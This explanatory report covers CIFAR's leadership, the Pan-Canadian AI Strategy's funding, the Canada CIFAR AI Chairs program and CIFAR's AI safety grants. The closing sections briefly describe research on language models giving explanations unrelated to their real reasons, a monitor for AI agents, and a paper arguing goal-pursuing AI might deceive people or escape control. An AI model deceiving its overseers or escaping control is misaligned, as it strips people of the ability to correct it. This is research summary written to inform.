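# CIFAR, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

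## What CIFAR is, who leads it and how it gets its mandate

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto research charity founded in 1982. It funds long-running groups of scientists and scholars from many countries. It has also administered the research and talent funding of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy since 2017, when the federal program began. Much of this work is appointing Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A Chair is a researcher, usually a university professor, who holds a renewable five-year award and belongs to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Since late 2024, CIFAR has also run a safety research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body. In June 2026 the government released a new national strategy, AI for All, which keeps and expands the Chairs program. Sums below are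 in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.

CIFAR's ordinary work is quite different from a national AI program. Its members keep their university posts and meet in networks. In early 2025 there were fifteen of these, on subjects as different as quantum materials and fungi. In Discovery Pod's *Canadian Institute For Advanced Research (CIFAR) With Stephen Toope, President & CEO* (2025), a podcast interview, Toope said the groups last so long because researchers show the weak points of their work only to people they trust, and trust takes more than one meeting to build. Some groups have continued for decades, with CIFAR reviewing them and bringing in new people along the way.

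### Why Ottawa chose CIFAR

CIFAR's first program, in the early 1980s, was on artificial intelligence, robotics and society, Toope told Hemmadi (2022) in *From Cambridge to CIFAR*. It helped bring the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2004 Hinton began to lead a second CIFAR program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks at the time. The program gave the few who were interested some money and, probably more important, regular meetings with each other. Its members included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University. They and Hinton later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep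 learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

By 2017 deep learning had become the main method in AI, and large American companies were hiring the people who understood it. In its March 2017 budget, the federal government pledged $125 million for a national strategy to keep these people in Canada and attract more, and it chose CIFAR to run the strategy. CIFAR suited the role because it had backed the field before it was fashionable, already knew the leading researchers, and belonged to no single university or province, which mattered because the money had to be divided among Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto.

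Alan Bernstein was CIFAR's president at the time. When CIFAR (2022) announced his successor, board chair Bill Young credited Bernstein with developing the strategy. Young did not describe the dealings with the federal government, so it is hard to tell how much Bernstein's persuasion mattered and how much the fame of Hinton and Bengio did.

### Who decides what

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department in charge. It sets the policy and pays for it through contribution agreements, which are contracts that give an outside body money for stated purposes and require it to accept targets and reporting duties. CIFAR holds such an agreement for research and talent. It awards the Chairs, runs national training and research programs, and supports the research and teaching centres at the three institutes. The institutes recruit researchers together with universities,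 which employ them as professors.

CIFAR therefore has a good deal of say over people but very little over the size of the budget. Some of the federal money for the institutes also does not pass through it. In the second phase of the strategy, each institute could receive up to $20 million for commercialization, which means helping businesses use AI and researchers start companies. The Government of Canada's official overview, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists this money under a separate heading from CIFAR's share. Other organisations handle technical standards and computing power.

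CIFAR coordinates the research program but does not run the institutes, which also deal directly with ministers. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that in September 2026 Mila was negotiating for federal money to develop open-source AI, a task the government had given it under AI for All. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, put the amount in the "tens of millions". Amii had meanwhile taken on a $13 million program to teach Canadians about AI.

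### The people in charge

Bernstein led CIFAR from 2012 until 31 October 2022. He had previously run the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (the federal agency for medical research) and the Global HIV Vaccine Enterprise. At CIFAR he started open international competitions for new research programs and a scheme for early-career scientists. In September 2021 he announced that he would not seek a third five-year term. His letter, *An Announcement from our President & CEO* (Bernstein, 2021), also contains his clearest statement of what a body like CIFAR is for. He credited decades of steady support from governments and donors with results that included deep learning and work on early childhood and the social causes of ill health. He wrote that fundamental research depends on such support, which is rare. The history of Hinton's program fits this argument well, but it is one success chosen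 in hindsight, and the letter does not count the long-term investments that failed.

Stephen Toope took over as CIFAR's fifth president on 1 November 2022. An international lawyer, he had led the University of British Columbia and then the University of Cambridge, and had sat on CIFAR's board from 2014 to 2017. *President to President* (Do, 2022) records a conversation with Bernstein in which Toope promised not to change what was already working.

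He did want some changes. In his first interview in the job, he told Hemmadi that CIFAR should get better at handing its findings to governments, health systems and companies that could use them. He said that CIFAR, though global, was really an organisation of the Global North, and that its programs needed people from Africa, India, Southeast Asia and Latin America. In his view, Canada had to stand mainly with the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan, but could not avoid working with Chinese scientists on problems such as climate change and food.

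Hemmadi also asked Toope about a common criticism of the AI strategy, that Canada was paying for research that benefited American firms. At the time, the chief scientists of all three institutes had roles at foreign or foreign-linked companies: Hinton at Google, Bengio at ServiceNow and Richard Sutton at DeepMind. Toope answered, "I don't think there's a problem." He said that every country tries to attract such laboratories, and that graduates need somewhere to work because Canada has few large technology companies of its own. He conceded that the country needed a strategy that would not leave it in that position forever. This is a reasonable defence of having the companies nearby, but it does not settle who ends up owning the results, which is what the critics were asking.

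Toope said in the 2025 podcast that governments could no longer pay for research as they had in the 1960s. He hoped to raise donors' share of CIFAR's funding, then 35 to 40 per cent, to a majority within a few years. He has also pressed the federal government to spend more on people. Friesen (2025) reported his case in *Canada should invest in its research talent pipeline* in June, a month before CIFAR asked Ottawa for a large new sum. The two positions are compatible, because the Chairs are a national program that CIFAR runs for the government and few donors would want to take it over. But whenever the government expands the program, donors' share of CIFAR's funding falls, which makes his target harder to reach.

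Elissa Strome is the strategy's executive director at CIFAR and works with the heads of the three institutes. She has defended the program mostly by pointing to the talent it attracts. She told Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, that Silicon Valley pays far more, but some of the best researchers still choose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the company of the other Chairs.

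Sovereignty has become a major theme in Canadian AI policy. In a September 2026 interview, Be Giant's *An AI expert on Canada's tech independence*, Strome defined it loosely as "having the capability to do the things you want to do", and added that a country need not do them alone. She said Canada cannot match American or Chinese spending, so it should work with middle powers such as Germany, France, Britain and South Korea, and give its start-ups enough capital to stay. Safety was one of the reasons given in the interview for choosing these partners, since they include members of the international network of AI safety institutes, to which Canada belongs. She also said that any medical AI built on Canadian patients' data would need their consent and strong privacy protection.

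Neither post appears to have changed hands. Toope signed CIFAR's response to AI for All as president on 4 June 2026, and Strome was still executive director in the interview of 16 September. The one recent change near the top was on the other side of the organisation, where Kate Geddie, the interim head of CIFAR's global research programs, took the job permanently in February 2026.

### The money, from 2017 to 2025

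The $125 million from 2017 funded a first phase that ran to 2022. It paid for the first Chairs, the three institutes and CIFAR's national programs.

The federal budget of April 2021 added $443.8 million to the strategy and widened its purpose. CIFAR had been the centre of the first phase. In the second it received $208 million over ten years, to March 2031, a little under half of the new money. Of the $443.8 million, $162.2 million was for academic talent, chiefly the Chairs. Commercialization received $185 million over five years, of which the institutes could draw $60 million. A further $40 million went to computing power for researchers and $8.6 million to technical standards. The government added $174 million in its fall economic statement of 2024, including $24 million over three years for the institutes' commercialization work.

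CIFAR set out its plans for the second phase only in June 2022, when the minister launched it (Sandusky, 2022, *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). That was fourteen months after the 2021 budget provided the money.

The ten-year funding ran until 2031, but Chairs awards last five years, so any that started after March 2026 would outlast the money. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to Solomon to ask for $434 million. Journalists obtained the letter through access-to-information requests, and it became public in January 2026. Hemmadi (2026) gave the breakdown in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*: $186 million to extend the Chairs program to 2036, $108 million for commercialization, $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' start-ups, and $65 million for administration and operations.

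The four organisations argued that after 31 March 2026 Canada would "effectively have no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment". Academics look for new posts nine to twelve months ahead, so the uncertainty was already affecting decisions about the following year. *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (Canadian Press, 2026) reported that foreign universities and companies were making generous offers, and that Chairs had left for ETH Zurich, MIT and Elon Musk's xAI.

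The point about timing is strong, because it follows from the length of the awards and the end date of the money. The evidence of a talent drain is thinner. The two news reports mention places that some Chairs went to, but no rate of departure and no comparison with earlier years, and the organisations giving the warning were the ones that would receive the money. (The Logic, the outlet that published the breakdown, had itself disclosed in 2022 that the chair of its board also sat on CIFAR's.)

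The November 2025 budget, the first under Prime Minister Mark Carney, included a general $1.7 billion plan to attract talent from abroad but left out the request to extend the Chairs. Solomon's office told journalists that decisions about the Chairs would come with the updated AI strategy, which the government was preparing two years ahead of the scheduled renewal.

In May 2026 CIFAR committed the last $24 million of its $162.2 million. Strome said then that public talk of a new strategy had been enough to tide the program over, and that without it "we would be in trouble". She said all existing Chairs had funding until at least March 2027, so there would be no gap if the government extended the program before then.

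### AI for All and what has happened since

The government released AI for All on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is the full text, and McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, picked out the commitments that concern the institutes, among them $50 million for CAISI. Set beside the letter of July 2025, the promises look like this:

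| Request, July 2025 | Promise, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| $186 million to extend the Chairs program to 2036 | An increase from 130 Chairs to nearly 200, with no sum or end date beside it |
| $108 million for commercialization | $130 million for the institutes' commercialization programs |
| $75 million for a start-up fund | A description of a US$100 million fund that Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital had already launched, with no federal contribution stated |
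| $65 million for administration and operations | No matching item in McLauchlan's list |

The institutes got $22 million more for commercialization than they had asked for. The government also promised about 70 additional Chairs, a large increase, but did not say how long the awards would last or how much each would be worth. That makes the promise's value to CIFAR unclear and hard to compare with the dollar amount requested for the Chairs. Toope welcomed the plan the same day in CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), and added that keeping the best researchers would take "sustained, long-term investment".

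CIFAR cannot spend money promised in a strategy until the promise becomes a contribution agreement, and neither ISED nor CIFAR appears to have announced a new agreement. However, McGill University has reported that CIFAR named six new Chairs, two of them at McGill, and renewed a third McGill professor's award, all under AI for All. CIFAR had already committed the last of its old Chairs money in May, so it has probably received new funds or a firm assurance of them. If the new money took as long to arrange as the second phase's did, it would arrive in August 2027, about five months after March 2027, the date that Strome gave.

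### The National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On 2 October 2026 Carney created a council to advise on how AI for All should develop. CIFAR has no seat on it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names thirteen members, and neither Toope nor Strome is among them:

- Ajay Agrawal
- Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the safety research organisation LawZero
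- Sanja Fidler, chief executive of Veeda AI
- John Graham
- Gillian Hadfield
- Jordan Jacobs, managing partner of the investment firm Radical Ventures
- Eric Lamarre
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- Senator Thomas Pitfield
- Jody Thomas
- Louis Vachon
- Michelle Zatlyn
- Patrick Pichette, chief executive of the new federal agency Digital Transformation Canada, who sits ex officio

Most of the affiliations come from Hemmadi (2026), *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*. Some council members have ties to CIFAR. The letter of July 2025 named Bengio as one of CIFAR's Chairs, and Pisano's institute co-signed it.

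The council gives advice, with the help of a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Ministers and their departments remain responsible for decisions, so the council has no power over CIFAR's funding. But its remit includes both research and talent, and Carney plans to take an active part in setting its agenda, according to *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026). If the council discusses the future of the Chairs, it will do so with Mila's chief executive as a member but not CIFAR's.

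## How a Canada CIFAR AI Chair is chosen, paid and renewed

To become a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher needs a nomination from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute. The International Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists, evaluates the nomination and advises CIFAR's board of directors, which decides. CIFAR (2018) described this procedure when it announced the first committee. It probably still applies, since CIFAR's 2025 job advertisement *Director, AI Research* lists helping the same committee with nominations and reviews as one of the duties.

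The institutes nominate candidates. CIFAR can reject a candidate but the procedure doesn't let it nominate one, so the split between Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto in any year depends a good deal on whom each institute and its partner universities have hired. The university job can come first, as in the University of Alberta's recent hiring campaign, where new professors joined the tenure track and then became eligible for nomination (Amii, 2026).

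The 2018 committee had eight members, including its chair, Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton. Four held posts at technology companies: Jennifer Chayes at Microsoft, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, Yann LeCun at Facebook and Fei-Fei Li at Google Cloud. The others were Antoine Petit, who ran France's national science agency, Sebastian Seung of Princeton and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam. They were well qualified to judge machine learning research but not entirely detached, because large technology companies were competing with Canadian universities for the same people, and four members (LeCun, Petit, Seung and Welling) also had roles at CIFAR. The membership has probably changed since.

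### Spending and renewal

Mann (2018) reported in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* that the first Chairs could spend their funding, which also included a personal stipend, on direct research costs such as equipment and graduate students' salaries.

Chairs seem to have more freedom than holders of most research grants, which pay for a project that the applicant has described in advance. In CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025), Siamak Ravanbakhsh of McGill credited the award with allowing "risk-taking and spontaneous exploratory research", and David Rolnick said it had supported students in areas that are hard to fund. These are promotional interviews, but in a federal survey reported in ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 85 per cent of the Chairs who responded also named the flexibility to recruit researchers and students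 as a benefit of the program.

Much less is public about renewal. CIFAR's job advertisement mentions "5-year assessments", so the committee presumably reviews a Chair's work towards the end of each term. The first renewals of the strategy's second phase came in April 2023, when seven Chairs at the Vector Institute received another five years (Hemmadi, 2023, *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*). It is not clear what standard they had to meet, or how many Chairs have sought renewal and been refused.

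On its main web page about the Chairs, CIFAR promises "long-term, dedicated research funding" but gives no standard award amount, spending rules or test for renewal. It may set these out in its agreements with universities. Other federal programs publish more of their terms. Canada Research Chairs, a separate program covering all fields, has a public administration guide that lets a university refuse spending that breaks the rules. The University of Lethbridge's *Management of Canada Research Chair Allocations* (2018) gives the value of that program's junior awards and states that they could then be renewed only once.

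### From 29 Chairs to 143

CIFAR originally planned to appoint about 50 Chairs, at least half of them from outside Canada. The first 29, announced in December 2018, worked at nine universities. Simpson reported in *CIFAR names first cohort of Artificial Intelligence Chairs* that 14 were new recruits and 15 were researchers the program helped to keep. Galang (2019) reported in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* that the second round added 17. By June 2022 the total had passed 100, and the Government of Canada (2022) said that half had come from abroad.

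| Date | Number of Chairs |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | 29 |
| April 2019 | 46 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| 2024–25 | 126 |
| May 2026 | 143 |

The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from ISED, the next one from CIFAR's 2024–25 impact report, and the latest from *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026).

The table makes the recent growth look steadier than it was. Davidson lists 22 new appointments in May 2026, and taking them away from 143 leaves about 121 Chairs just before that round. That is eight fewer than in 2023–24. ISED had set a target of 135 by 31 March 2026, so CIFAR probably missed it by around 14 and then passed it two months later. (This assumes that CIFAR and ISED count Chairs in the same way and that none of the 22 was already in the total.)

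The size of the expansion to 200 Chairs under AI for All also depends on the starting count. The Government of Canada counted from 130, which gives the common figure of about 70 more. But CIFAR had announced a total of 143 two weeks before the government published the strategy, which makes the increase at most 57. If the six new Chairs that McGill later reported are all additions, and nobody has left, about 50 are still to come. CIFAR will have to appoint more people than that to reach 200, because it must also replace Chairs who leave.

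### What a Chair costs

In the May 2026 round, CIFAR committed $24 million to 42 people, an average of about $571,000 each, or $114,000 a year over five years. The average does not show the size of individual awards, because the round included both new and renewed Chairs, who may receive different amounts, and the $24 million was what remained of the $162.2 million for academic talent.

The average was much higher at first. The first 29 Chairs shared $30 million, which is about $1.03 million each, or $207,000 a year if the awards ran for five years. CIFAR has not explained the difference. It may have cut the standard award, given less for renewals or spread the last of its money over as many people as possible.

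An average of $114,000 a year is modest compared with other federal awards. A Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, meant for researchers early in their careers, paid $100,000 a year in 2018. The new Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs, part of the $1.7 billion plan to attract talent from abroad, pay either $500,000 or $1 million a year, according to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*. Even the smaller amount is more than four times the average for the AI Chairs. A university trying to recruit a famous AI researcher from another country might now do better to apply for a Goldenberg chair first.

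Some of the strategy's talent money goes to the institutes, which can spend it on hiring professors who might not become Chairs. Amii did this on a large scale. Dividing the whole $162.2 million by the number of Chairs would therefore give a misleading figure.

### Why Amii received most of the May 2026 round

Thirty-two of the 42 Chairs belong to Amii, against five each for Mila and the Vector Institute. Amii had 20 of the 22 new appointments and 12 of the 20 renewals. (BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* has 20 new Chairs and 22 renewals. CIFAR put the Vector Institute's two newcomers under the heading "Nominations", which may have caused the confusion.)

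The new appointments are probably due mainly to a hiring campaign that began in January 2023. Amii agreed to give the University of Alberta $30 million over five years to hire 20 professors. The university's *U of A and Amii usher in a new wave* (2023) says the money came from the federal strategy through CIFAR. Only five of the posts were in computing science. The other fifteen were for combining AI with health, energy or Indigenous initiatives, and the gift also supported four existing positions, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii funds 20 new research chairs in AI at U of A* (2023).

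The university eventually hired 25 people, and it announced the end of the campaign on the same day that the new Chairs were announced. The University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026) says that "some" of the 25 have become Chairs but doesn't give a number. Fifteen of Amii's 20 new Chairs work at the university, and many of them were probably hired through the campaign. If so, federal money helped pay for their jobs and then funded their awards. The hiring money came to at most $1.2 million per new professor, more than twice the average Chair award in the May round.

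Amii's remaining new Chairs are outside Alberta, at the University of British Columbia and Simon Fraser University. Most of its renewed Chairs were established researchers in Alberta, including Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, who led DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory together before it closed.

Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, explained the interest in people from other fields by telling Hemmadi that "bilingual" researchers, who are versed in two subjects, will do the most to make AI useful. The new Chairs include Russell Dinnage, a biologist from Florida International University, Erin Grant, a cognitive scientist from New York University, and Blair Attard-Frost, who is prominent in Canadian debates on AI policy.

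Chairs from other fields give Amii access to problems and data that a computer science department would not have, and they know which of those problems matter. For example, Ross Mitchell, an existing Amii Chair, created Jenkins, an open-source program that writes up doctors' notes. According to the federal strategy, hundreds of emergency physicians in Alberta use it and see up to 20 per cent more patients per shift. Amii may also find such Chairs easier to keep, since an AI company is less likely to make a very large offer to a biologist than to a specialist in language models. But choosing them is harder, because a panel like the one from 2018 could rank machine learning researchers with some confidence but would need outside help to compare one of them with an ecologist or a public policy scholar.

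### Awards and budgets that end at different times

CIFAR appoints Chairs in groups, so their awards also end in groups. The group from May 2026 has funding to 2031, but others will finish much sooner. Strome said that all Chairs had funding until at least March 2027, which suggests that the first awards could run out around then. A five-year award that began in early 2022 would end at about that time.

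March 2027 is also the end of the federal fiscal year. Without an extension by then, CIFAR would have had no money for renewals. Chairs whose terms ended in 2027 could have lost their awards, whatever the quality of their work, while the Chairs appointed in May would have kept theirs.

The first phase had a similar problem. Its funding covered 2017 to 2022, but a five-year award made in December 2018 would last until late 2023. The 2021 budget came in time to prevent any trouble. ISED has some room to adjust. According to its evaluation, CIFAR's funding timeline changed several times and money was carried over from one year to the next. This flexibility helps when spending is slow, but not once all the money is committed. A renewable award is also worth less to a professor who does not know whether there will be money to renew it.

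### Chairs who work for companies

Strome has acknowledged that industry pays far more than universities. Chair funding averages $114,000 a year, much of it for students and equipment, so it will not close the gap. Some Chairs also work in industry, and CIFAR's directory shows a company beside at least thirteen names. It lists Roger Grosse with Anthropic, Joelle Pineau with the Canadian AI company Cohere, Colin Raffel with Hugging Face, Dzmitry Bahdanau with ServiceNow, and five people with DeepMind.

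Some of these entries look out of date. Sanja Fidler's entry lists NVIDIA, but the prime minister's office described Fidler in October 2026 as chief executive of Veeda AI. Jeff Clune's entry lists Google DeepMind but not Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up Clune recently co-founded to develop self-improving AI. Hemmadi reported that investors valued the start-up at US$4 billion in its first funding round. CIFAR renewed Clune's award in May 2026. The directory does not show whether any of these roles is full-time, part-time or unpaid.

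CIFAR's page on the program has no rules about outside work either. Its agreements with the universities may include some, and the universities usually have conflict-of-interest policies. But an outsider cannot tell how much of a Chair's time the public is paying for.

There is a good case for allowing Chairs to work for companies. If CIFAR banned it, some of the best-known Chairs would probably give up the award or leave the university, and their students would lose a supervisor. Links with industry can also produce things people use. In ISED's survey, 48 per cent of Chairs had collaborated with a private company, and two-thirds of those said it had led to new or improved products, processes or services. Nineteen per cent said their research had led to a new company, for a total of 18 companies. The Chairs reported these results themselves, and the figures do not show how many of the companies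 are in Canada or would have existed without the award. The figures also cover every kind of collaboration, not only paid work for a company.

One objection to Chairs running start-ups is that they have less time for students and may steer them towards questions that suit the company. Another concerns who benefits, a question that Toope's defence of foreign laboratories left open in 2022. When a Chair has a good idea, it may be hard to tell whether it came from the publicly funded laboratory or the private one.

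Clune's renewed award of around half a million dollars is unlikely to influence what a company worth US$4 billion does, but Canada can get a leading researcher who still teaches and supervises students at the University of British Columbia. That could be a bargain if Clune spends half the week there, but a poor use of public money if it is a few hours a month. CIFAR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the minimum time a Chair must give to the university and keeping the list of company roles up to date.

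### Chairs who leave

CIFAR's published totals show only the net change in the number of Chairs, so they give only a rough minimum for departures. If the number fell from 129 in 2023–24 to about 121 just before the May 2026 round, at least eight people left the program in about two years. The true figure must be higher because CIFAR also appointed new Chairs in that period, including some of the eleven new and renewed Chairs announced in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025).

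A Chair who leaves the program may stay in Canada, for example after retiring, failing to win a renewal or joining a company in Toronto. Press reports show that some Chairs moved abroad, to ETH Zurich, MIT and xAI.

A name missing from the directory does not prove that someone has left. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning for health, was one of the first 29 Chairs and told Mann in 2018 that Canada's political climate had played an important part in the decision to come. Ghassemi is no longer listed, but neither is Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, whose award CIFAR renewed in May 2026.

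## How CIFAR funds AI safety research

Some Chairs worked on AI safety before CIFAR had a program for it. The program began with CAISI, the federal AI safety institute, which the government launched in Montreal on 12 November 2024 with $50 million over five years. CAISI is an office within ISED and has no power to regulate. It relies mainly on the National Research Council and CIFAR for research.

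### Who sets the questions

The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity and joint tests of AI models with other countries. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 of these projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

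Researchers propose the projects in CIFAR's part, and CIFAR chooses among them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada agreed to give CIFAR $27 million between 8 November 2024 and 31 March 2029, according to the public record of the contribution agreement. That is a little over half of CAISI's original budget.

CIFAR calls its program independent, meaning that scholars rather than officials decide what to study. The directors have promised that the results will generally be public and open source. But ISED funds the program and lists the results it expects, including trained researchers and material that policymakers can use. Nothing in the public record of the agreement gives the government a say over individual findings, but CIFAR has a reason to stay useful to the department that would renew its funding in 2029.

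### The directors and the council

Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, both Chairs, co-direct the program. Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studies computer security and privacy in machine learning. Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, works on health law and the regulation of AI.

A research council advises them. It meets monthly by video, and its members receive a small honorarium. CIFAR invited people in any field to apply for three of the seats, but almost all the council's members came from inside the national AI strategy. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven people, including the directors. Five are Chairs, three are managers at the institutes, one is Strome and one is the National Research Council's chief digital research officer. Only Mathias Lécuyer, a computer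 scientist at the University of British Columbia, has none of these positions. Nobody on the list represents an AI company or a civil society group.

CIFAR awarded the first grants through an open competition that closed on 27 February 2025. Its announcements describe the winning projects but not how reviewers scored them. One of the ten winners was Sheila McIlraith, who had joined the council in February. In a field this small, funders often have applicants among their advisers, and the usual remedy is for them to recuse themselves. CIFAR may well have done this, but it didn't say so in its announcement.

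### The grants so far

| Date | Type of award | Projects | Amount | Projects that include a Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants | 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| November 2025 | AI Safety Networks | 2 | $1.4 million | 2 |
| February 2026 | Alignment grants | 4 | $660,000 for one year | 3 |
| March 2026 | Catalyst Projects on social questions | 8 | Over $1 million | 2 |

Catalyst Grants are small awards for early-stage work. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* that CIFAR planned to award up to six, but it funded ten. Each provided $100,000 for one year and supported up to two postdoctoral researchers, whose salaries could easily use up most of the money. One recipient, Mijung Park, wanted to stop image generators from producing sexual content or reproducing private data they had memorized, and another, Alán Aspuru-Guzik,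 planned an aircraft-style black box for autonomous chemistry laboratories.

Each AI Safety Network is a larger team with two years and $700,000 to build something people can use. One is making a tool to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence. The other works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for toxic or offensive language, so automated moderation can penalize people for ordinary speech. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the team will build the first bias and safety tests for Pidgin, with help from a network of citizens in Nigeria.

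These twelve projects make up the $2.4 million first-year total that Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. That is about 9 per cent of the $27 million, although a quarter of the agreement's term had passed by the end of 2025. CIFAR itself must have spent even less that year, because the Networks receive their money over two years and the International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in poorer countries, is paying for part of the Pidgin project.

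In February 2026 CIFAR added four grants through the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Each project receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, but CIFAR's pledge of up to $1 million would not cover a second year for all four at the same rate. The pledge is a small part of the fund, which had grown to more than £27 million with new money from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers, as Davidson (2025) noted in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. The fund gives Canadian researchers access to computing power and expert advice that CIFAR could not easily afford, but it depends partly on the companies whose products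 they study.

The eight projects of March 2026 brought in many more people from outside computer science. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes work by economists, psychologists, political scientists and Indigenous governance specialists. For instance, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will survey a representative sample of voters several times to learn whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change political views more than a single conversation does. Michael Inzlicht will test whether a chatbot's expressions of empathy lead people to trust poor medical advice.

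This appears to be the latest round. The 24 projects total about $4.1 million, or 15 per cent of the $27 million, and the agreement is nearly a third over. The remaining money must also cover administration, training and events, but CIFAR would still need to spend much faster to use it all by March 2029. A cautious start makes sense when a field has few specialists, and it means most of the program's choices have yet to be made.

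Even the full amount is tiny compared with what companies spend. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) contrasts it with Amazon's plan to invest about US$25 billion a quarter, most of it in AI. Régis admitted there was no easy answer to this gap. Papernot suggested using cryptography to make a system's developer, rather than the public, bear the cost of testing and monitoring it.

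### What some of the projects do

Bengio's Catalyst Grant funds research into why language models write what they do. A model asked why it gave an answer can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with the actual cause. Bengio's method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many different candidates, roughly in proportion to their scores, instead of searching for the single best one. In this project, the candidates are possible hidden explanations for a statement. The project would assess how accurate these explanations are and use them in a monitor that watches AI agents and helps prevent harm. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes this plan. CIFAR has not announced any findings from the project.

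CIPHER is a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor, a Chair at Amii, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI that can analyse several kinds of media with human experts' judgement. They intend to give the tool to civil society groups around the world. It was still in development in January 2026, when CIFAR presented it as one of the program's main projects. Its usefulness will depend a good deal on how often it mistakes ordinary political argument for a foreign campaign, and CIFAR has not given an error rate.

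The courts Network has a similar difficulty. One of its directors, Maura Grossman, distinguishes two kinds of case, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. When both sides accept that someone used AI, the court mainly has to judge whether the tool was valid and reliable. When they dispute whether a video is real, it has to determine whether the events happened. Existing commercial detectors are opaque and mostly unreliable, according to CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025), so the team plans a free tool that would show when its result is uncertain. Its members have said that getting even 50 to 70 per cent of the way to ruling out fake material would be a big improvement. That might be good enough for deciding which evidence needs an expert's attention, but it would be dangerous for a judge to treat the result as proof, because the tool could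 also cast doubt on a genuine video.

Another project tackles failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations, a developer who tries 100,000 random conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Bei Jiang, a Chair at Amii, plans to adapt statistical methods that engineers and scientists already use for rare events. One common approach is to test the situations most likely to go wrong much more often than they normally occur, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the extra tests. Jiang's grant is one of the four from February 2026, which Brooks (2026) describes in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

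In its review of 2025, CIFAR also credited the program with two projects at the institutes. Mila's AI Safety Studio is developing safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots, and the Vector Institute compared 11 leading AI models. Neither project was among the twelve announced awards, which account for the whole $2.4 million. CIFAR may have supported the two projects in some other way, or may have included them because the institutes are its partners.

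The Vector study is the only one of these projects that clearly has published results. Vector released them in April 2025, two months before CIFAR announced its first safety grants. The models it tested did well on many tests of knowledge and reasoning but had trouble with open-ended tasks such as software engineering. Companies have since replaced all of those models, so the rankings are of little use. The code and method may stay useful for longer, since Vector made them public so others can use them on newer systems.

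### Safety research by the Chairs

Much of the Chairs' safety research is not directly connected to these grants. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argued that AI systems built to pursue goals in the world might deceive people or escape their control. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories, answer questions and report how uncertain it was, but have no goals of its own. It could also check other AI systems' plans and block dangerous ones. The monitor in Bengio's CIFAR project is a small part of the same idea.

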